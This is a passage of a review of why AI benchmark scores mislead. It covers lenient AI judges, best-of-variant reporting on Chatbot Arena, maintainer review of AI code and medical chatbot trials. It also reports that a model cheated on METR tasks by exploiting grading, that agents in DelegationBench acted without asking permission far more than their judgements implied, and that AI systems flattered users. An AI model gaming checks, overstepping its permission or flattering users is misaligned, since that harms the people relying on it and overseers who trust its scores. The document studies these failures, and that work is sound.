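| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its attempts were the same in all three rows, so the scoring rule alone changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, gives too low a result if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. It may also bias the result if the model cheats more often on tasks that it cannot otherwise solve.

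METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Evaluators can find exploits by reading transcripts, especially those of surprising successes on long tasks, but they count only the cheating they detect. They can also prevent some exploits by grading outside the agent's workspace, as PLE's evaluators did. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats.

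### Lenient AI judges

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge. If the judge accepts some wrong answers, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of correct answers, a the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

reported score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. A system that is right 60% of the time will score 65%. A weaker system that is right 30% of the time will score 42.5%, a larger increase, because it gives the judge more wrong answers to accept. A strong system that is right 90% of the time will score 87.5%, slightly below its true level. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the weakest and strongest systems from 60 points to 45.

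Evaluators can estimate a and b by having experts grade a sample of answers, including both those the judge accepted and those it rejected. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected score:

p = (reported score − a)/(1 − a − b)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a reported score of 65% corresponds to a corrected score of (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system. The judge may accept more wrong answers from a fluent system that makes them look convincing, so experts may need to grade a separate sample of that system's answers.

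The choice of judge can also change which model appears best. When two AI judges graded the same answers from five leading models to difficult mathematics problems, they produced different scores and rankings. Human reviewers checked cases where the judges disagreed and found that the same judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. The judges disagreed more often on harder problems, which best separate strong models.

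### Reporting only the best of several attempts

Reported scores can be too high even when every task is sound and every grade is correct. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, measures each score with a standard error of 2 points, and publishes only the highest. Because the variants are equally good, the highest score comes from the luckiest one and probably overstates its ability.

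The size of the effect can be calculated if the variants' errors are independent and normally distributed. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single variant scores less than x standard errors above the true level. The probability that all k variants do so is Φ(x)ᵏ, which gives the distribution of the highest score. On average, the highest score is 0.56 standard errors above the true level for two variants and 1.54 for ten. In the example, the published score will on average be 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, too high.

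Variants of one model usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, which reduces the effect. If the errors in any two variants' scores have a correlation of ρ, each error consists of a shared part and a separate part with a variance of 1 − ρ times the total. Picking the best variant selects only for luck in the separate part:

expected excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × eₖ

Here eₖ is the average for k independent variants, such as 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 2 points, the expected excess in points is:

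| Variants tested | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

If the variants differ in quality, the developer will also tend to choose a better one, so part of the winner's lead is real. Its score still includes some luck.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that the correlation is easy to misjudge. They studied five variants of a small model on two tests, one of 1,319 mathematics questions and one of 14,042 knowledge questions. When all the questions were pooled, the variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. But the final score weighted the two tests equally, and the smaller test contributed about 91% of the chance variation in that score. The correlation between final scores was only 0.46. In the ten-variant example,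 using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would put the excess at 1 point instead of 2.3. The correlation also depends on what the evaluator treats as random. When Yang and Chen sampled whole subjects in the knowledge test instead of single questions, it rose to 0.92.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand and still be statistically significant, given a minimum correlation between the variants. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. One of the other three would no longer be significant if the developer had tested three or more.

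#### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

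Private testing also gives developers data about what users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore improve on this kind of question without having seen the exact test, and the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

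In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised improvements but disputed several of the paper's claims. It replied that any provider may submit as many private variants as capacity allows, and that larger companies naturally submit more. It also rejected the claim that identical copies of a model could receive substantially different scores. The copies in question were rated 1069 and 1054, with overlapping margins of error.

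Selective reporting turns chance variation into a higher published score. Arena is right that such a gap could arise by chance, but that does not answer the objection to selective reporting. If the margin of ±27 on the higher rating is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points. The highest score among ten identical copies, tested independently, would then be about 21 points too high on average.

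Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, rather than the model that people could download. The platform said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The platform released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and updated its policies. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A buyer could not have obtained all those scores from any single model.

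Under the September 2025 version of LMArena's policy, the leaderboard includes only generally available models, and a public log records changes to the method. The listing rule addresses the mismatch between the ranked and released models in the Llama 4 case, but it does not by itself stop a company from testing many variants and releasing the one with the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

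Selective reporting also affects claims about scientific discoveries. An announcement that an AI system has solved an open mathematical problem seldom includes the number of problems the system failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom instead fixed a list of 68 unsolved problems and gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A developer that has tested ten variants can similarly remove the selection effect by running the winner on fresh tasks and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

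## Why a sound test score may not predict performance in use

Suppose a coding agent scores 60% on a benchmark with sound grading, no contamination and enough tasks that chance has little effect on the result. The score shows that the agent solves about 60% of tasks like these under the conditions of the test. A software firm that uses the score to conclude that the agent can do part of its programmers' work must assume that four things are the same in use as in the test: the mix of tasks, the standard the work has to meet, the people who use the agent, and the agent's freedom to act.

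The mix of tasks can vary greatly even within one trade. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR used for a March 2026 study, the original programmers had changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier METR study of a coding agent, the average was over 500. In medicine, by contrast, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) point out in *SymptomAI* that some tests use detailed reports of unusual and difficult cases, unlike the complaints people have in everyday life.

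Reweighting the results, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals, can correct for a different mix of cases. It does not help when the standard, the users or how freely the system can act changes, because there are no test results from the new conditions to reweight.

### A stricter standard of acceptance

A code change succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes to accept, must also approve it. METR asked four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to decide whether to accept 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed 95 issues (reported faults or requests) in those three projects. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, and all but 31 had already passed the automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI model had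 written each change.

Because maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejected. This would be unfair if the tests were too strict, but METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

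The adjusted share of the models' attempts that maintainers would have accepted was, on average, 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the automated tests about 58% of the time, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after adjustment.

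METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 changes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, so there is still a real gap.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its changes did not actually work. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The automated score would overstate an agent's usefulness more for a firm that has to maintain the code for years than for one that needs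 a script for one afternoon and might not mind bad style.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The study covered one benchmark and one harness, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025.

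The maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automatic checks that projects usually run. They may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would raise the human baseline and so widen the adjusted gap. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

### Users who must supply the facts

Medical exam questions present the relevant facts in a clear order, whereas patients have to decide what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In a study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

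*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether AI models help people who have to describe a medical problem themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

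The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The results for each model show that the exchange failed in two places:

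| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Mentioned in conversation with a user | Included in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Performance fell partly because users gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

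Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if users had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model. People using the models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone had chosen correctly only 56.3% of the time. For a health service deciding where to send patients, that score was more relevant than the models' 94.9% for naming conditions, which would have been misleading even without the problems that users introduced.

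#### Newer models and better results

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and participants acted out written scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the trial. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers responded to this kind of objection, arguing that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

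More recent work shows that better design can reduce the first loss. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of an AI agent that discussed their real symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy averaged about 28% higher. The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five entries included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a healthcare provider. This measures whether the agent got enough information, but not whether users understood the list or acted on it sensibly.

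Users with medical training can do much better with a model than without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who used a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. Medical students are more likely than the general public to know which facts matter and which suggestions make sense, so the result supports giving such a tool to trainees but provides little evidence about giving it to patients.

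Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE also performed well with real patients under close supervision. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, 98 patients in Boston talked to it before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians monitoring the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they noted one hallucination and added clarifications in five cases. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the doctors' final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. The clinic had excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints. Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) adds that Google has since begun a nationwide trial comparing AI-supported visits with ordinary ones.

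None of these three studies measured whether untrained people make better decisions when they use a newer model on their own. A Chinese trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, was designed to measure this. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants, who used either an AI model or ordinary internet search, and gives a completion date of July 2025.

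Tests without users could also make a system look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health tool recommended too little care for 52% of emergencies in a set of written cases. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the product is designed for a conversation with follow-up questions, not a single response. That defence depends on the model asking for the information it needs. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and reports that they often recommended non-urgent care when they had too little information to decide.

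### Freedom to act

An agent that can send emails or delete files has to decide when to check with its user first. Evaluators usually test this by showing a model a proposed action, asking whether to go ahead, and comparing its answers with human labels. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) examined whether these scores show how agents behave when they do the work themselves.

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios with four possible responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judged each one five times. The scenarios include 48 pairs that are meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. In one version the agent would move an image to the Trash, where the user can restore it, and in the other it would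 delete the image permanently. A careful agent should be more willing to move the image to the Trash without asking than to delete it permanently.

A system can agree closely with human labels even when it ignores the features that should affect its decision. Pochampally demonstrated this with a simple rule that chose a response by looking for certain words. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models reacted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it is a constructed counterexample and not a fair competitor to the models.

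The format of the question also mattered. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including some that reordered the options or didn't list them. The share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by only 4.2 points between formats, but for GPT-OSS-20B it varied by 52.5 points. A buyer who saw results from only one format could not tell whether the model was cautious or only appeared so because of the format.

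Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question at any time, but every model did so less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often (in 73.4% of cases), had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks.

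The experiment does not explain this drop. The models had to devise their own actions in the tasks, and the instructions did not mention permission. Some models may have chosen a safer action that did not need approval, so not asking for permission is not always a mistake. The scenarios were artificial, and the students agreed only moderately about when an agent should act. The results are therefore better evidence that the models' judgements differ from their actions than evidence of how often deployed agents overstep.

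Three of the models became much more accurate when Pochampally gave them written rules about which actions needed approval, scoring between 97.3% and 100%. A company that deploys an agent can therefore rely less on the model's own judgement by stating these rules in advance, although the tests used simple cases in which the rule settled the answer.

*PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models assess reports of patient safety incidents, found a similar difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both gave highly accurate verdicts, but GPT-5 almost never passed ambiguous cases on to a person. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might treat the two as interchangeable, even though only GPT-5.5 would be at all suited to deciding which cases staff see.

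### Testing whether scores predict use

Researchers can tell whether a score predicts performance in use only by comparing it with results in use. Bean and colleagues did this for two cheaper alternatives to their trial. The first was a set of 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

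The researchers then had another AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants, and their choices of what to do were only weakly related to the participants' choices. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing what to do succeeded or all ten failed.

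Other scores have predicted performance better. In DelegationBench, each model used the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it was more willing to act when judging, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. But differences between models in their judgements did not predict differences in their tool use. A developer could therefore use the judgements to find situations in which its own agent is likely to act without asking, but a buyer should not use them to choose the most cautious agent.

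METR considers benchmarks useful for comparing models but warns against reading a score as the share of real work a model can complete. In its study, maintainers accepted a larger share of the work from newer models, but this share appeared to rise more slowly than the automated scores. The difference between the two rates was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

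Breda and colleagues found that accuracy held up fairly well in a new population. Their agent's top five diagnoses included the reported one for 77.7% of Fitbit users and 72.6% of a general US panel with a very different mix of illnesses. A score is more likely to carry over when the new setting changes the cases but not the task or the standard of success.

#### What a predictive-validity study would need

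A study of whether test scores predict performance in use has to start from a particular deployment decision. For prescription renewals, researchers might test a range of AI systems on written cases, then have each system handle real requests while physicians check every decision before it takes effect. Physicians who do not know the test scores would judge which decisions were serious errors, and the rate of those errors would be the outcome. A control group of requests handled by physicians alone would show whether a system improves on current practice. The harness and the patients should match those in the planned deployment, and a system meant to act without prior review would need a further trial without that review.

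Errors in measuring the outcome make a good test look worse. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation between test scores and performance is 0.8, and the reliability is 0.86 for the test and 0.5 for the outcome, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.8 × √(0.86 × 0.5), or 0.52. Expert judgement can be noisy. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted.

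The study should also include systems with low scores. Researchers who follow only the systems that passed the test will see a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation. If r is the correlation across all systems, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that in the full group, then under a linear relationship with constant scatter

correlation in the selected group = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

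If test scores correlate with performance in use at r = 0.7, reducing the standard deviation of the scores from 10 points to 3 lowers the expected correlation to 0.28. A test that is useful for rejecting weak systems may therefore seem to predict almost nothing among the leading systems. Low-scoring systems can take part safely in the renewal study because a physician checks each decision before it reaches a patient.

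Finally, the study needs to include enough systems. If ten systems show a correlation of 0.5 between score and outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the test might have no predictive value. With 50 systems, the interval narrows to 0.26 to 0.68. Few buyers could run a trial that large, but several hospitals or firms could pool their results if they used the same test and measured the same outcome.

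## How people come to trust a score too much

Suppose a system scores 95 on a test where comparable systems average 80. People who take its true score to be about 95 will usually overestimate it, even when nothing has inflated the result, because a system that scores far above the average has probably had some luck. If it took the test again, it would on average score lower.

### Adjusting a score towards the average

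A careful reader believes only part of the system's lead. Let x be the observed score, m the average for comparable systems and w the share of the lead she believes, so that her estimate is m + w(x − m). If true scores vary between systems with variance V, and chance error has variance E, the average squared error of her estimate is

(1 − w)²V + w²E

The part with V grows when she dismisses real differences between systems, and the part with E grows when she mistakes luck for ability. The total is smallest when w = V/(V + E), which is the reliability coefficient, r. The best estimate of this kind is therefore

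r·x + (1 − r)·m

With a reliability of 0.6 and an average score of 80, the estimated true score of the system that scored 95 is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80, or 89. Treating 95 as the true score overstates the system's expected performance by 6 points. The same formula raises below-average scores, so a system that scored 65 would have an estimated true score of 71.

The estimate of 89 is uncertain. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points, the uncertainty remaining after the test has a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.4), or 3.8 points. A system that scored 95 would then have only about a 40% chance of meeting a hospital's requirement for a true score of at least 90.

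The answer also depends on which systems count as comparable. Leading systems might average 90 and differ so little that the test's reliability among them is only 0.36. Within that group, the same score of 95 gives an estimate of about 92. A buyer should therefore choose the comparison group before seeing the score.

This adjustment corrects only for chance, so the reader has to subtract any known inflation first. If contamination added 5 points to this system's score and nothing to the others, the corrected score is 90 and the estimate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80, or 86. Subtracting the 5 points at the end would give 84, which is too low because the adjustment has already removed 2 of those points. If contamination raised every system's score by 5 points, the average also has to be corrected, from 80 to 75, and the estimate is 84.

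### Inferring one ability from another

The adjusted score estimates performance on more tasks of the same kind. People who decide where to use an AI system often go further, and infer from its success at one kind of task that it will succeed at another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a better model perform worse in use. They write a model's performance in use as

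Σ h(x)·t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h(x) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance, but when people choose what work to give the model, the shares depend on what they believe it can do.

In one example, a model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may conclude that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic and that the stronger one can do all mathematics. If she then gives the weaker model only arithmetic, it will always be right. If she gives the stronger model equal amounts of all three kinds of work, it will be right two-thirds of the time.

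Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people make such inferences. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed AI model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey drew its questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and produced 18,972 examples. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change respondents' estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to.

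They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these changes of mind, and used it to simulate what people would believe about eight AI models. Their measure gives credit for confidence in a model's correct answers and for doubt about its wrong ones. It can also give wrong answers extra weight, to represent a user who relies on the model only when she is, for example, at least 99% confident. Results for three of the eight models, where higher is better, were:

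| Model | 50% confidence required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best result of the eight models when errors mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. In one failure, people who saw Llama-2 track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question, but it got that question wrong.

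The reversal in the simulation is small. At the 99% level, the measure mostly reflects the chance people would give a model of correctly answering the questions it actually gets wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, they would put that chance slightly above 60% on average. Nobody in the study deployed a model, and all eight models are now old. The study is good evidence that people's confidence can be misplaced, but weaker evidence that more capable models generally make this worse.

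#### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these mistakes because they assume AI finds the same things difficult as humans do. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on problems people found easy and those they found hard.

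The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and paid them for accuracy. The average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right, but participants expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so telling them the model's overall score would not have corrected their mistake. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail a problem lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy, and those who saw it solve one raised their expectations more if the problem was hard.

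In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants who saw the AI system presented as human-like chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw it presented as a neutral "black box".

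Over-trust was the less harmful mistake here. With ten problems of each kind, the best policy would solve 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI system handled every problem and 10.1 if people did. The balance would be different in a job where an error on an easy case could kill someone.

Projection can also lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers misread the question as a person might, and others were bizarre, but a separate group of parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make a humanlike error by explaining where to install one, or a bizarre error by recommending a brand of baby food. Among parents who saw the more bizarre errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49%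 of those who saw the more humanlike ones.

A later experiment did not find the expected effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were in simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were in complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The pattern of errors was easy to see and participants received a summary of the results, so they may have had less need to guess. A few surprising failures in a long conversation would be harder to interpret.

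In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants lowered their ratings of an AI system by about 30 points when it missed a person on the track, and by about 12 more when a human would easily have seen that person.

#### Expecting AI to choose as people do

People also misjudge what an AI system will choose when there is no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an online experiment run in January 2025 with 300 people in the US. Participants made nine economic choices, such as how much to bet or how much to share with a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

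When they had 100 tokens, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32, but it gave away 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants who gave more themselves also expected GPT-4o to give more. Those with more experience of AI tools did not predict more accurately.

"Alignment" here means agreement with people's preferences, so the experiment does not measure trust in AI's abilities. It is still relevant to how much autonomy people grant AI, because someone who expects a system to choose as she would has less reason to check its choices. He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a system can harm such a user. Suppose her loss from a choice is the square of its distance from her ideal, and choosing without studying the case gives an average loss of 1. A system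 that misses her ideal by 2.1 would give a loss of 4.41. If she perceives only half the miss, she expects a loss of 1.10 and makes the decision herself. After an update, the system misses by 1.9, which would give a loss of 3.61, but she now expects only 0.90. If the effort of studying the case would be a greater loss than that, she delegates the decision and ends up worse off than before the update.

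### Averages that hide a weak component

Developers often summarise several abilities in one average. A reader who expects those abilities to be highly correlated will treat the average as a guide to each one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that study participants held this expectation about an AI agent even after seeing evidence against it.

*Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives an invented example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average of 0.79 looks respectable, but a firm that used the model to answer customers' legal questions would send out fluent, coherent answers that were often false.

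An average makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but not when the work needs every component to succeed. If the four scores were independent pass rates, only 0.92 × 0.41 × 0.95 × 0.88, or 32%, of the model's answers would pass on all four. Even if the failures overlapped as much as possible, no more than 41% could pass. Gilda and Gilda therefore recommend using the lowest score by default when safety is at stake. Evaluators can also compromise between the average and the lowest score by giving more weight to the lower scores. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from lowest to highest, the result here is 0.71. Evaluators should state which method they used to combine the scores.

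Ranking models by their lowest score instead of their average can change which ones lead. On HELM Capabilities, a public leaderboard that then covered 22 models and five tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by average score but twelfth by lowest score, because it scored only 0.28 on a test of difficult mathematics. On another HELM leaderboard, with 54 models and ten tests, the top five by average and the top five by lowest score had no model in common. This second result exaggerates the problem, because the lowest score was often for translation, which the leaderboard measures on a scale where even good systems get low numbers.

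The lowest score is also more affected by chance. The lowest of ten scores for equally strong abilities tends to be too low, just as the best of ten equally good variants tends to score too high. A buyer can avoid both problems by setting a separate minimum for each ability the job requires and using enough test tasks to measure each one.

### Labels, certificates and published accuracy

Better information might correct people's expectations. Most experiments on this involve individuals deciding whether to take a system's advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how a hospital committee or a regulator would respond.

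Publishing an AI system's accuracy can keep people from trusting it too much when it performs poorly. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected guesses from GPT-4 to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. When participants did not know the 20% adviser's accuracy, following it made them less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them the figure prevented this loss. For the 60% adviser, disclosure changed little because its accuracy already matched what people expected.

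People do not always rely on a good system, even when they know how accurate it is. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who knew that their AI adviser was right 90% of the time reached an accuracy of only 65%. As in the medical trial described earlier, they did far worse than if they had followed every suggestion from the model. Knowing the adviser's accuracy did help somewhat, since participants who had to judge it from experience did worse.

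People can avoid relying on an AI system too much or too little. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Castillo and Monreale (2022) varied the accuracy of an adviser in a game and found that players mostly relied on it sensibly. But the players' later answers about how willing they were to accept the system reflected its accuracy less well than their behaviour had. A survey of users' trust may therefore be a poor guide to how they use a system.

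*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter them. A label that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect. Labels that warned of flattery reduced people's trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the label and the kind of trust, but had limited effect on how much the system's advice influenced them.

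Evidence on the effect of certificates is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites an experiment in which trust labels increased users' trust in AI, but warns that the effect is not universal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels. It also cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may value certificates without changing their behaviour when they see one, or labels may make little difference to people who already trust a system.

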